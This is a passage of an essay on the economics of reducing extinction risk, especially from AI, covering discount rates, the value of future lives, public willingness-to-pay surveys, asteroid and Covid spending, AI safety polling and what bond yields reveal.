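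### Growing out of danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that delay could sometimes increase risk, rather than reduce it as assumed so far. In their view, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Richer societies value life more relative to consumption, so they would eventually choose to spend more on protecting themselves. If so, faster growth would get humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

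Suppose the world faces a 1% risk of extinction every year until its income has doubled, after which it can afford to be safe. At 2% growth, income takes 35 years to double, and the chance of surviving until then is 71%. At 4% growth, it takes half as long, and the chance is 84%. Even if the faster growth raised the risk to 1.5% a year, the chance would still be 77%, so the extra annual risk would be worth accepting.

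Faster growth can reduce risks that build up with time, such as the risk of nuclear war, but if the danger comes from a particular invention, growing faster means facing it sooner. The risk of an AI takeover seems closer to the risk from an invention, since most of it would come when developers first built systems that people couldn't control. Faster growth would reduce that risk only if safety improved faster than AI did. Delaying AI would prolong exposure to other dangers, including the misuse of existing AI systems, but published estimates of those dangers suggest that the added risk would be small by comparison. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carried a risk of 0.1% a year, a one-point cut in AI risk would offset about ten years of exposure to them.

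A pause could also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Governments might pause too early, find nothing useful to do with the time, and be unwilling to pause again later. They might exempt military projects, which would move the work to places with less oversight. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. The table of acceptable delays assumes that the delay cuts the risk by one point. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, and otherwise the risk stays the same, the acceptable delay is half as long.

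## How counting future people changes the value

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what living people will give up for their own safety. A roofer who wants extra pay for a dangerous job is thinking about their own death, and perhaps about their family, but not about people who might be alive in 2300. Extinction would also prevent all later births, but a price based on VSL includes that loss only as far as people alive today care about it. Wage studies can't measure how much they care, because the job risks in those studies don't threaten later generations.

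Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include "altruistic willingness to pay", their term for what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. Surveys could measure this directly. There is some precedent in a US Department of Justice rule on access to public buildings, which appealed to what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

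Many philosophers would object that a future person's life matters whether or not anyone alive today would pay for it. They count future lives directly, and their totals depend almost entirely on how many lives they assume.

### From 12 billion lives to 10 quadrillion

Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* has one of the smallest counts of future people. He put the cost of an asteroid that killed everyone at $600 trillion. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) explains that this is 6 billion deaths, doubled to account for future lives, at $50,000 each. Posner sketched some alternatives to ordinary discounting but didn't use them, so only the doubling accounts for future people. His $336 quadrillion total, mentioned earlier, uses the same 12 billion lives but values each far more highly.

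The $50,000 is so low because Posner cut the usual value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive, and the rule has an absurd result. A smaller asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people is likely enough that the reduction doesn't apply, so Posner valued those lives at $2 million each. The smaller disaster would therefore cost $3 quadrillion, five times as much as human extinction. A one-point risk is far above his threshold, so the $2 million value would apply, and cutting the risk would be worth $240 trillion, half of it for future people.

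Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted all future human lives when estimating the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against asteroids. The Lifeboat Foundation reported the result as about $2.50 per year of life saved. If the population stayed at 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, people would live a total of 16 quadrillion years. A $20 billion defence that halved a one-in-a-million risk of losing all this would save 8 billion expected years of life, at $2.50 each. This calculation does not discount future years. On the same assumptions, a one-point cut in extinction risk would save 160 trillion expected years of life.

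Asteroid defence can look worthwhile even if we ignore the distant future. According to a passage that RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) attributes to Matheny, ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending up to $32 billion a year on it, compared with the $4 million the United States was spending, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation.

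The most quoted total comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10 quadrillion future lives of normal length. Bostrom assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists, which rules out discounting future lives. A one-point cut in risk is then worth 100 trillion lives, 1.2 million times the 83 million expected deaths it prevents among people now alive. A millionth of a point is still worth 100 million lives. If people settled other planets or minds could run on computers, the estimates would have dozens more zeros.

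### What discounting does to the total

Suppose 8.3 billion people are alive at any time for the next million years, and everyone alive now has 40 years left. A one-point cut in extinction risk then adds 83 million expected years of life for every year of the future. At a discount rate of r, an endless future counts as 1/r years, which is 100 years at 1% and 33 years at 3%.

| Discount rate | Years of life gained from one point, all generations | Years gained by people now alive | Ratio |
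|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 trillion | 3.3 billion | 25,000 |
| 1% | 8.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 3.0 |
| 3% | 2.8 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.4 |

Multiplying the $34 trillion that one point was worth to Americans by these ratios gives $49 trillion at 3%, $104 trillion at 1% and $850 quadrillion, or about 7,000 years of world output, at 0%. The 0% figure assumes humanity has one million years left, and it would double if humanity had two million. At 1%, the second million years would add almost nothing, because 99% of the value comes in the first 460 years.

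Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since investments grow and an extra dollar will mean less to richer people. Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later, yet applying a 3% rate to lives makes one death today as bad as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, recommend lower rates for the far future but say that even human extinction doesn't deserve infinite weight.

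A better reason to discount future lives is that future people may never exist. *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post, uses the continuing risk of catastrophe as the discount rate, which gives humanity an expected future of 8,200 years and another trillion people. A one-point cut in extinction risk is then worth about 10 billion future lives. That is 120 times the expected deaths it prevents among people alive today, but a ten-thousandth of its value on Bostrom's figures.

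When Charles Jones added just one future generation to his spending model, the best level of safety spending rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. As described earlier, both numbers seem to count ten years of lost consumption as one. But the increase still implies that survival has become about 3.7 times as valuable in his model. With all ten years of cost counted, that raises the best level from zero to roughly 5% of GDP a year. So even under Jones's pessimistic guess about how much risk money can remove, people who care about their children's generation as well as their own should spend a lot on safety.

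### Does anyone lose by never existing?

Some philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these "person-affecting" views, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who never exist lose nothing, so their absence adds nothing to the value of preventing extinction.

That still leaves the 3.3 billion expected years of life that a one-point cut saves for people now alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, another forum post, assumed 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, which would lower the figure to 2.5 billion.

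Person-affecting views have difficulty with policies that change who comes to exist. Suppose a government ruins its country's soil, and people there go hungry two centuries later. Under a better policy, couples would have met at different times and had different children, so the hungry people would never have existed. The policy made none of them worse off, but most of us would still say the government did something wrong. If so, future people must count in some way. But it doesn't follow that failing to create a happy person is as bad as letting one die, and the largest totals are based on that assumption.

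Someone who gives future people full weight may still doubt that preventing extinction is special. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, conclude that in standard population models it isn't. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a summary of their work, points out that bed nets also affect how many people will ever live. Saving 83 million people from malaria would make the population 1% larger than it would otherwise be. If every later generation were also 1% larger, this would add about as many future people as cutting a low extinction risk by one point. Counting descendants would then multiply the value of both by the same huge factor, which wouldn't change the choice between them.

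How counting future people changes the value of cutting extinction risk depends on whether a larger population today means a larger one forever. If the Earth can support only so many people, extra births now would probably mean fewer later, and the population would end up the same size. Extinction, unlike extra births, would then change the long-run total.

### Surviving AI only to meet something else

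To last a million years, humanity would have to survive everything that comes after AI. David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction risk is high have often failed to apply their pessimism to later centuries.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, if humanity survives it, and the same risk of extinction, r, after the present one. Surviving this century is then worth

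v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Lowering this century's risk by D is therefore worth D × v/r. With 8.3 billion people alive at any time, a century contains 830 billion years of life, which gives these values for one point:

| Risk in each later century | Value of one point, in centuries | Years of life gained | Multiple of the gain to people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 42 billion | 12.5 |
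| 1% | 1 | 830 billion | 250 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.3 trillion | 2,500 |

If the risk is 20% in every century, including this one, then removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.2 × v/0.2 = v, the value of one century of human life. Counting future people still makes a one-point cut 12.5 times as valuable, a substantial increase but far less than a factor of a million.

Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also disputes Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a point. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years (10 million centuries), humanity would have to keep extinction risk down to about 1 in 540,000 per century, which no single safety project this century could do.

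The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", the idea behind Aschenbrenner and Trammell's case for faster growth. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, a point is worth 200 times as much as if it stays at 20%. People have a reason to expect such a fall if they believe that AI is a one-time danger and that well-controlled AI would then help guard against others. Those who expect a series of equally dangerous inventions should accept a value closer to the top row of the table. Disagreement about the risk in later centuries may therefore affect the value of a point more than any disagreement about this century's risk.

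Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether anything we do now will make a predictable difference in the far future. Longtermism is the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects in the far future. A project might make humanity more likely to be alive in 100 years but barely change the chance that it is alive in a million years, because later events could undo the benefit or would have produced it anyway. Tarsney models how such effects fade if people spread through space and if a stable population remains on Earth. The case for longtermism looks strong for someone willing to maximise expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, most of that value comes from tiny chances of enormous payoffs, and many people don't want to commit resources to those.

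### What a democracy would accept

Shulman and Thornley think the future-people argument justifies too much. If 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, then cutting the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a point is worth a billion lives, and almost any sacrifice by people alive today becomes worthwhile. A government that took this seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and raise taxes and cut pensions, health care and parks to pay for all this. Voters would vote that government out. Bostrom himself calls maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends.

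They propose instead that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports far more spending than today. They expect this to reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because the best projects pass the ordinary test and later ones achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a point, but adding it to the other removes only a quarter of a point. Both measures reduce the same danger, so each leaves less risk for the other to remove. The ten independent dangers discussed earlier showed the opposite pattern, since removing each one made removing the others more valuable.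 How much risk a cost-benefit policy would leave depends on which pattern is more common, and nobody has shown which is.

Toby Ord disagrees that longtermism leads to extreme demands. Most of us believe people matter equally wherever they were born, but we don't conclude that a government may impoverish its citizens to help foreigners. Ord thinks we can show equal concern for people in other centuries while keeping the same limits on what anyone has to give up. People drafting policy can also take account of what voters will accept. He adds that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up future lives. For example, someone might feel that we have no right to be the last generation after 10,000 others handed humanity down to us.

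Ord's own budget is moderate. He estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks, and suggested raising that at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, with 1% of output as a possible long-term target. He considers this similar to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which is about 2% of one year's American GDP. But their sum covers a decade, so it comes to about 0.2% a year, a fifth of his long-term target.

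Ord is right that caring about future people doesn't commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice. But if limits on sacrifice keep the budget reasonable, then its size depends on those limits and hardly at all on the number of future people. An official can use cost-benefit analysis, but not those limits, to work out how much risk $1 billion has to remove to be well spent.

Counting future people makes the biggest practical difference to projects that do little for anyone alive now. For example, a refuge might let 10,000 people survive a disaster that killed everyone else, and later rebuild civilization. It would save only about one person in 830,000, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would value it at almost nothing, but it could preserve nearly the whole future. Shulman and Thornley would fund such refuges based on the public's altruistic willingness to pay, so the budget would depend on how much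 people care whether a disaster kills everyone or almost everyone.

### Does the public think extinction is uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might have a billion years ahead of it.

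Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% rather than 99% to make recovery more believable. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Those who chose the last two counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

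The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the question. The first was the plain version, the second replaced the people with zebras, and in the third the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth reminded people to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last said that survival would lead to a very long future, better than today in every way. They repeated the study with 855 Americans, and used the first and last versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

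| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Plain | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

The reminder about the long term doubled the share in both countries. The effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and many don't think about the lost future until someone mentions it.

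Four times as many people die in the first step, from 0% to 80%, as in the second, so anyone who cares only about people now alive should call the first difference greater. The plain answers therefore aren't necessarily a mistake. The reminder also nearly gave people the argument for the other answer, and some may have gone along with it. Participants said only which difference was greater, so the study's percentages can't be turned into a price. In a separate American sample of 183 people, the average answer to whether an extra happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, just above the middle, which only weakly supports totals that treat every possible future life as equal to a present one.

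No outside team seems to have directly repeated the comparison in published work. The closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the first study. In two American samples and a Chinese one, 66% to 70% of people said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, while 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to future generations, and the pain of those who died. So the public does care about future people, at least when a survey offers them as a reason.

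How much future people matter to survey respondents depends heavily on the question. The median American in one of these samples thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, and 63% agreed that this should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

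## What people and governments have paid to avoid catastrophe

The calculations so far estimate what people should be willing to pay to avoid extinction, based on what they pay to avoid smaller risks. Governments have spent money on at least one danger that could kill everyone, but much less than these calculations would justify.

### Asteroids

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares Charles Jones's recommended AI safety budget with past efforts to prevent asteroid strikes. A large asteroid, like an uncontrolled AI, could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one also protects every other country. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but gave it little money to do so. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid roughly big enough to destroy a city.

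Chevalier uses annual probabilities of 1 in 700,000 for an asteroid strike that might end civilization and 1 in 20,000 for one that would devastate a local area. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so its chance of being hit by a smaller asteroid is roughly 1 in a million each year. The combined risk is about 2.4 in a million a year. Chevalier guesses that the American programme has halved this, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000, or 0.0012 percentage points, over ten years. Across 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,080 expected deaths. The programme cost $3 billion on a generous estimate, so the government paid about $0.75 million per expected death prevented.

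Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million, lower than the usual $10 million because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives in a decade. At that value, the same protection would have been worth about $31 billion.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the programme removed 5% of the risk instead of half, the implied value would be $7.4 million, almost exactly Jones's benchmark. Chevalier also counts a city-killer that lands anywhere in the United States as if it killed every American. Counting only the asteroids that might end civilization raises the implied value to $1.2 million. If the programme had reduced only the risk from city-killers, each of which might kill a million people, the government would have paid $600 million per expected death prevented.

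A low price doesn't always mean a low value, either, since someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 may value it far more. The $0.75 million shows how much the government valued American lives only if it could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes that it could, and says her estimate would rise if each additional dollar bought less protection. The government could certainly have bought more protection, since the search that Congress had ordered went largely unfunded for a decade. According to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, researchers who compared the costs and benefits of two asteroid telescopes, priced at $700 million and $800 million, found that the value they put on a life mattered most.

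Chevalier concludes that spending is probably low by the usual standards even after such corrections. That is believable, but the factor of ten is too uncertain to use in place of the values from wage studies and surveys.

### Why the budgets are small

One of Chevalier's explanations is that people see extinction as less bad than the sum of all the deaths. The asteroid figures can't test this, because a government that valued extinction correctly would have spent just as little if it doubted that deflection would work.

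Another possible explanation for the low spending is that the public struggles to judge very small risks and so puts little pressure on politicians. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it, yet NASA's budget request for that year gave it $138 million out of $25.4 billion. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, asked people in the United States and Britain to divide an imaginary disaster budget, and on average they gave asteroids about 10.5% of it. Those who overestimated the danger wanted to spend more. Misjudging the risk could therefore raise spending as well as lower it, and the bigger problem may be that few people choose candidates based on the issue.

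Chevalier's remaining explanation is free-riding on a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay. The economist Alex Tabarrok told South Carolina Public Radio (2015) that if everyone else chips in a dollar for asteroid defence, "I may as well keep my buck" and buy a chocolate bar. Governments solve this at home by taxing everyone, but no government can tax the whole planet.

Small countries have the strongest reason to free-ride. Suppose a measure would lower extinction risk by 0.01 of a percentage point and cost $10 billion. It would prevent about 600 expected deaths in Denmark, worth $5 billion at the OECD's value of a statistical life for the European Union, so Denmark would not pay for it alone. For the whole world it would be worth about $2.2 trillion, more than 200 times its cost. The United States would gain about $290 billion, so it should fund the measure even if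 no other country contributed.

Free-riding explains why most countries spend almost nothing on asteroids better than it explains the American budget. Chevalier's $0.75 million leaves out foreign lives, so the United States should still have spent more even if it valued only American lives. European spending per person is about half the American level, which is roughly what one would expect given Europe's lower incomes.

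Countries may cooperate less on AI than on asteroids, because they can profit from AI but not from an approaching asteroid. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its AI companies down, poorer countries that badly want the economic benefits might respond by taking more risks. Countries have cooperated on asteroids. Europe launched its Hera mission in 2024 to inspect the asteroid that DART hit, and American scientists are taking part. Most of Melamed and colleagues' respondents also felt some duty to protect other countries, even rivals.

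### Covid-19

People seem to have paid far more during the pandemic. Jones points out that Americans in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP, in lost economic activity, on a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. He suggests that if a 1% risk of extinction is three times as bad, spending a few percent of GDP on AI safety should not seem strange.

But the 0.3% died despite the precautions, so the 4% should be compared with the deaths that the precautions prevented, which nobody observed. Hall, Jones and Klenow used early forecasts that the virus would kill 0.44% or 0.81% of Americans if nobody acted. If those forecasts were right, precautions saved between 0.14% and 0.51% of the population. At today's GDP of $85,000 a person, 4% of GDP is $3,400 each, which implies a price of $0.7 million to $2.4 million per death prevented.

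Since the average victim would have lost 14.5 years of life, the price per year was roughly $46,000 to $170,000. A VSL of $10 million works out to $250,000 per year for someone with 40 years left, so Americans seem to have paid somewhat less than the standard values imply. The comparison is rough, because the 4% includes output lost to illness and broken supply chains but leaves out the harm from closed schools and months of isolation. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

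It also matters whether people chose to bear the cost. Jones cites a 2021 study in which Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of county and state borders where the legal restrictions differed. Visits fell by 60% overall, and the restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. People mostly stayed home because they were afraid of the virus. This is decent evidence that people chose to bear much of the economic loss, although visits to businesses are not the same as GDP.

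However, these people and governments were mainly protecting themselves. Someone who skips a restaurant meal during an epidemic is less likely to catch the disease that week, whatever the neighbours do. A government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier's main objection to the comparison is that nobody can protect just one household or country from extinction.

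Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion would lower extinction risk by one basis point. A person who gave $1,000 would lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth a tenth of a cent to them if the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The same gift would prevent 0.83 expected deaths worldwide. Even someone who paid thousands of dollars to avoid Covid would have no selfish reason to give the $1,000, though they might sensibly vote for a tax that made everyone pay.

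### Surveys about catastrophes

Researchers can get around free-riding by asking people what they would pay if everyone had to pay. In *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay*, Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2021) asked this about an international early warning system for infectious diseases. They surveyed 3,140 people in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands in March 2018, and 3,979 in the same countries in spring 2020. Respondents said how much extra tax they would pay each month for the system, first without being given any figures and then for particular cuts in risk.

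| What the system would do | Average payment per month, 2018 |
|---|---|
| No risk stated | €20 |
| Cut the risk of a year's bad health from 4% to 2% | €21 |
| Cut the risk of a year's bad health from 4% to 0% | €23 |
| Cut the risk of immediate death from 4% to 2% | €22 |

The risks in the last three rows covered the next three months. A year of payments at €22 a month comes to €264 for a two-point cut in the risk of death, which implies a VSL of €13,200. Ten years of payments would imply €132,000, still a tiny fraction of the European values in earlier sections. Respondents are very unlikely to have based their offers on the size of the cut, since they offered about the same amount when the researchers gave them no risk figure.

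The researchers also discarded any answer above 5% of household income as unrealistic. In the earlier worked example, a person would give up 26% of consumption a year for ten years for a two-point cut, so an answer that followed the theory would have been among the 1,104 discarded as outliers. The remaining payments average less than 1% of income. Martin and Pindyck used VSL to estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of consumption, and these surveys don't support that estimate.

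In 2020, during the pandemic, average offers rose by €7 to €9 a month, but offers from the 650 people who answered in both years stayed flat or fell. That year, 45% of respondents still agreed that outbreaks begin in other countries and that those countries should deal with them.

Surveys about other catastrophes are even harder to turn into a price. Melamed and colleagues' respondents divided an imaginary budget, so they gave up none of their own money. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that 69% of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but the researchers didn't tell them how much the danger would fall. In a more demanding survey about Covid, designed by economists at the University of Oregon, people in California, Oregon and Washington had to weigh fewer cases and deaths in their county against lower incomes, higher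 unemployment and limits on ten kinds of activity.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment that modelled extinction using real money. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing everything they had earned and being shut out of the rest of the game. They could halve the risk in a round for 2p, and halve it again for another 2p. For a player with £1 at stake, halving a 10% risk is worth 5p and halving it again is worth 2.5p, so both are worth more than they cost. Halving a 2.5% risk is worth only 1.25p, which is less than it costs. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, so they lost everything more often than they needed to.

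A government with the same habit would spend too much on asteroids compared with AI. American budgets for 2026 fit that pattern, since Chevalier reports that Congress and the president kept funding asteroid defence but cut spending on AI risk. But a game with pennies at stake is weak evidence about governments, and the cut has many ordinary political explanations.

### Why polls on AI give no price

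No published survey seems to have asked people what they would pay for a stated cut in the risk that AI kills everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes its figure of 70% of consumption from a model of a benevolent planner.

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), one of many polls about AI rules, the AI Policy Institute found that 78% of 1,007 likely voters in the US preferred mandatory safety standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. It also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

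Calculating a VSL requires both a payment and a cut in risk, and these questions specified neither. A voter who would pay $1 a year for safer AI and a voter who would pay $10,000 would both choose mandatory standards. The answers also depend on the alternative offered. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the other choice was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when it was data centres with safety rules.

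*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. The pollsters did not tell respondents how much safer the rules would make them or what losing the lead would cost their household. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Most people would like almost anything to be safer if it cost them nothing, so this result doesn't show how much they would pay for companies to meet that standard.

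The closest thing to a price comes from psychologists studying beliefs about the end of the world. According to IFLScience, they asked about support for three "extreme actions" against global risks: spending 10% of American GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. Jones's recommended budget, 15.8% of GDP, is higher than the spending they classed as extreme.

In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and people said it would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be the highest priority. They still thought society should spend far more on preventing it than it does now. These stated priorities don't establish how much a one-point cut in the risk is worth either.

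A usable survey question would specify both the cost and the size of the cut in risk. For example, researchers could ask people whether they would vote for a ballot measure that raises their household's taxes by $500 per person a year for ten years and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone in that time from 2% to 1.9%. Someone who would just barely vote for it has a VSL of about $5 million. Researchers would have to vary both numbers between respondents to find out whether people were paying attention to the risk, and the European pandemic survey suggests that many would not be.

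### What the world spends on AI safety

Nobody publishes a reliable total for current spending on AI safety. AI companies don't report it separately, and it is hard to define because the same research can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Governments have announced particular sums. In 2023, for example, Britain promised £100 million, or about £1.50 per person, for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

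The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts the right budget for the United States at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000, so the title implies that actual spending is below about $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion. Toby Ord estimates that the world spends no more than 0.001% of its output on all existential risks, which comes to $1.2 billion a year. The post's target is much less well supported than its claim that current spending is small, because it takes its range of 1% to 8% of GDP from Jones, who seems to have counted ten years of lost consumption as one.

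Chevalier's method can't turn today's spending into a value of life, because nobody knows how much that spending has lowered the risk. If $10 billion over a decade lowered extinction risk by one basis point, the world would be paying $12,000 per expected death prevented. If it lowered the risk by a hundredth of that, the price would be $1.2 million, and if it didn't lower the risk at all, the price would be undefined. Small budgets might mean that people place a low value on survival, or that officials doubt the research will work or don't believe in the danger.

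### What interest rates can reveal

Investors back their beliefs about the future with money, so economists have looked for signs of AI in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone much richer, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to die have less reason to save, and people who expect to be rich would rather borrow and spend some of the money now. With fewer savers and more borrowers, rates have to rise. Roughly,

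real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth.

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer. It is 1 with logarithmic utility and 2 with the curve from the worked example. Leaving growth aside, the formula gives the extra yearly interest that investors would demand on a thirty-year bond:

| Chance of extinction within thirty years | Rise in the real interest rate |
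|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 10 points |

Cutting the risk from 95% to 94% would lower the rate by 0.6 percentage points, while cutting it from 2% to 1% would lower the rate by only 0.03. The difference is another example of the dead-anyway effect, because a bond is useful only to survivors.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. They observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive for decades or the markets were badly wrong. They later added evidence that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates. That supports the part of the argument about growth, but no country's experience has tested the part about extinction.

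The table shows that low interest rates are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a 50% risk. Belief in a 1% risk would be too small to detect, because it would move bond yields by only 0.03 of a point, and they often move more than that in a day. Most of the case for spending money on AI safety needs only a risk of a few percent.

People who expect disaster may also not act as the theory predicts. An investor who bets on extinction can never collect, so investors can't profit from correcting a market that ignores the danger. Someone who wants to borrow heavily and spend it all before the end will struggle to find a lender. And a person who thinks they will probably die may still save in case they survive, because being old and poor would be worse than having spent less earlier.

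The link between interest rates and growth also has problems. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If people expect AI to bring cures in twenty years that they will badly want to buy, they have a reason to save now, which would lower rates. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower rates by making people more cautious. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that if people expect the wealthy to end up controlling most of the AI that replaces human workers, rates could rise well before advanced AI arrives, even if nobody fears extinction.

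In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how US government bond yields changed around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when five leading companies released major AI models. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means that a typical release either lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.13 percentage points or made investors expect slower growth. The extreme outcome could be extinction or limitless wealth, and bond prices can't be used to tell which, because savings would be useless in both.

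It would be odd if each better model made investors less worried about extinction. The releases were so close together that the periods around them, from 15 trading days before to 15 after, cover about two-thirds of trading days in those two years. Three of the releases were in November and early December 2023, when yields were falling sharply because inflation had eased. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether random dates would give similar results, and found that the falls in yields on longer bonds were too large to be likely by chance. But they had to assume that companies' release dates were as good as random, and with 15 dates, a few weeks of good news about inflation can greatly affect the result.

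Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds rose from roughly 1.5% at the start of 2023 to roughly 2.5% at the end of 2024, and was still near that level in late 2025. Heavy government borrowing and the end of central banks' bond buying are more likely causes than fear of extinction, and hopes for faster growth would also have raised yields. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the risk over thirty years by about 26 percentage points.

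Even if people came to expect extinction, they might not spend more to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* argues that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, and offers this as a reason humanity spends too little on reducing the risks from pandemics, climate change and AI. Someone who doubts there will be a future has less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including safety research that would take decades.

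## Why survey answers barely rise with the size of the risk cut

The Europeans surveyed about disease outbreaks offered almost the same amount whether or not the researchers told them how much the risk would fall. Economists call this scope insensitivity: the amounts people say they would pay rise far less than they should as the benefit gets bigger. This is a serious problem for pricing a one-point cut in extinction risk by asking the public, because the price is the payment divided by the size of the cut.

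### How much more people should pay

In theory, the amount people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death should be nearly proportional to the cut, so they should pay almost ten times as much for a cut ten times as large. For many other goods, theory doesn't determine how fast payments should rise. Someone who likes swimming might reasonably pay only a little more to protect ten lakes than to protect one.

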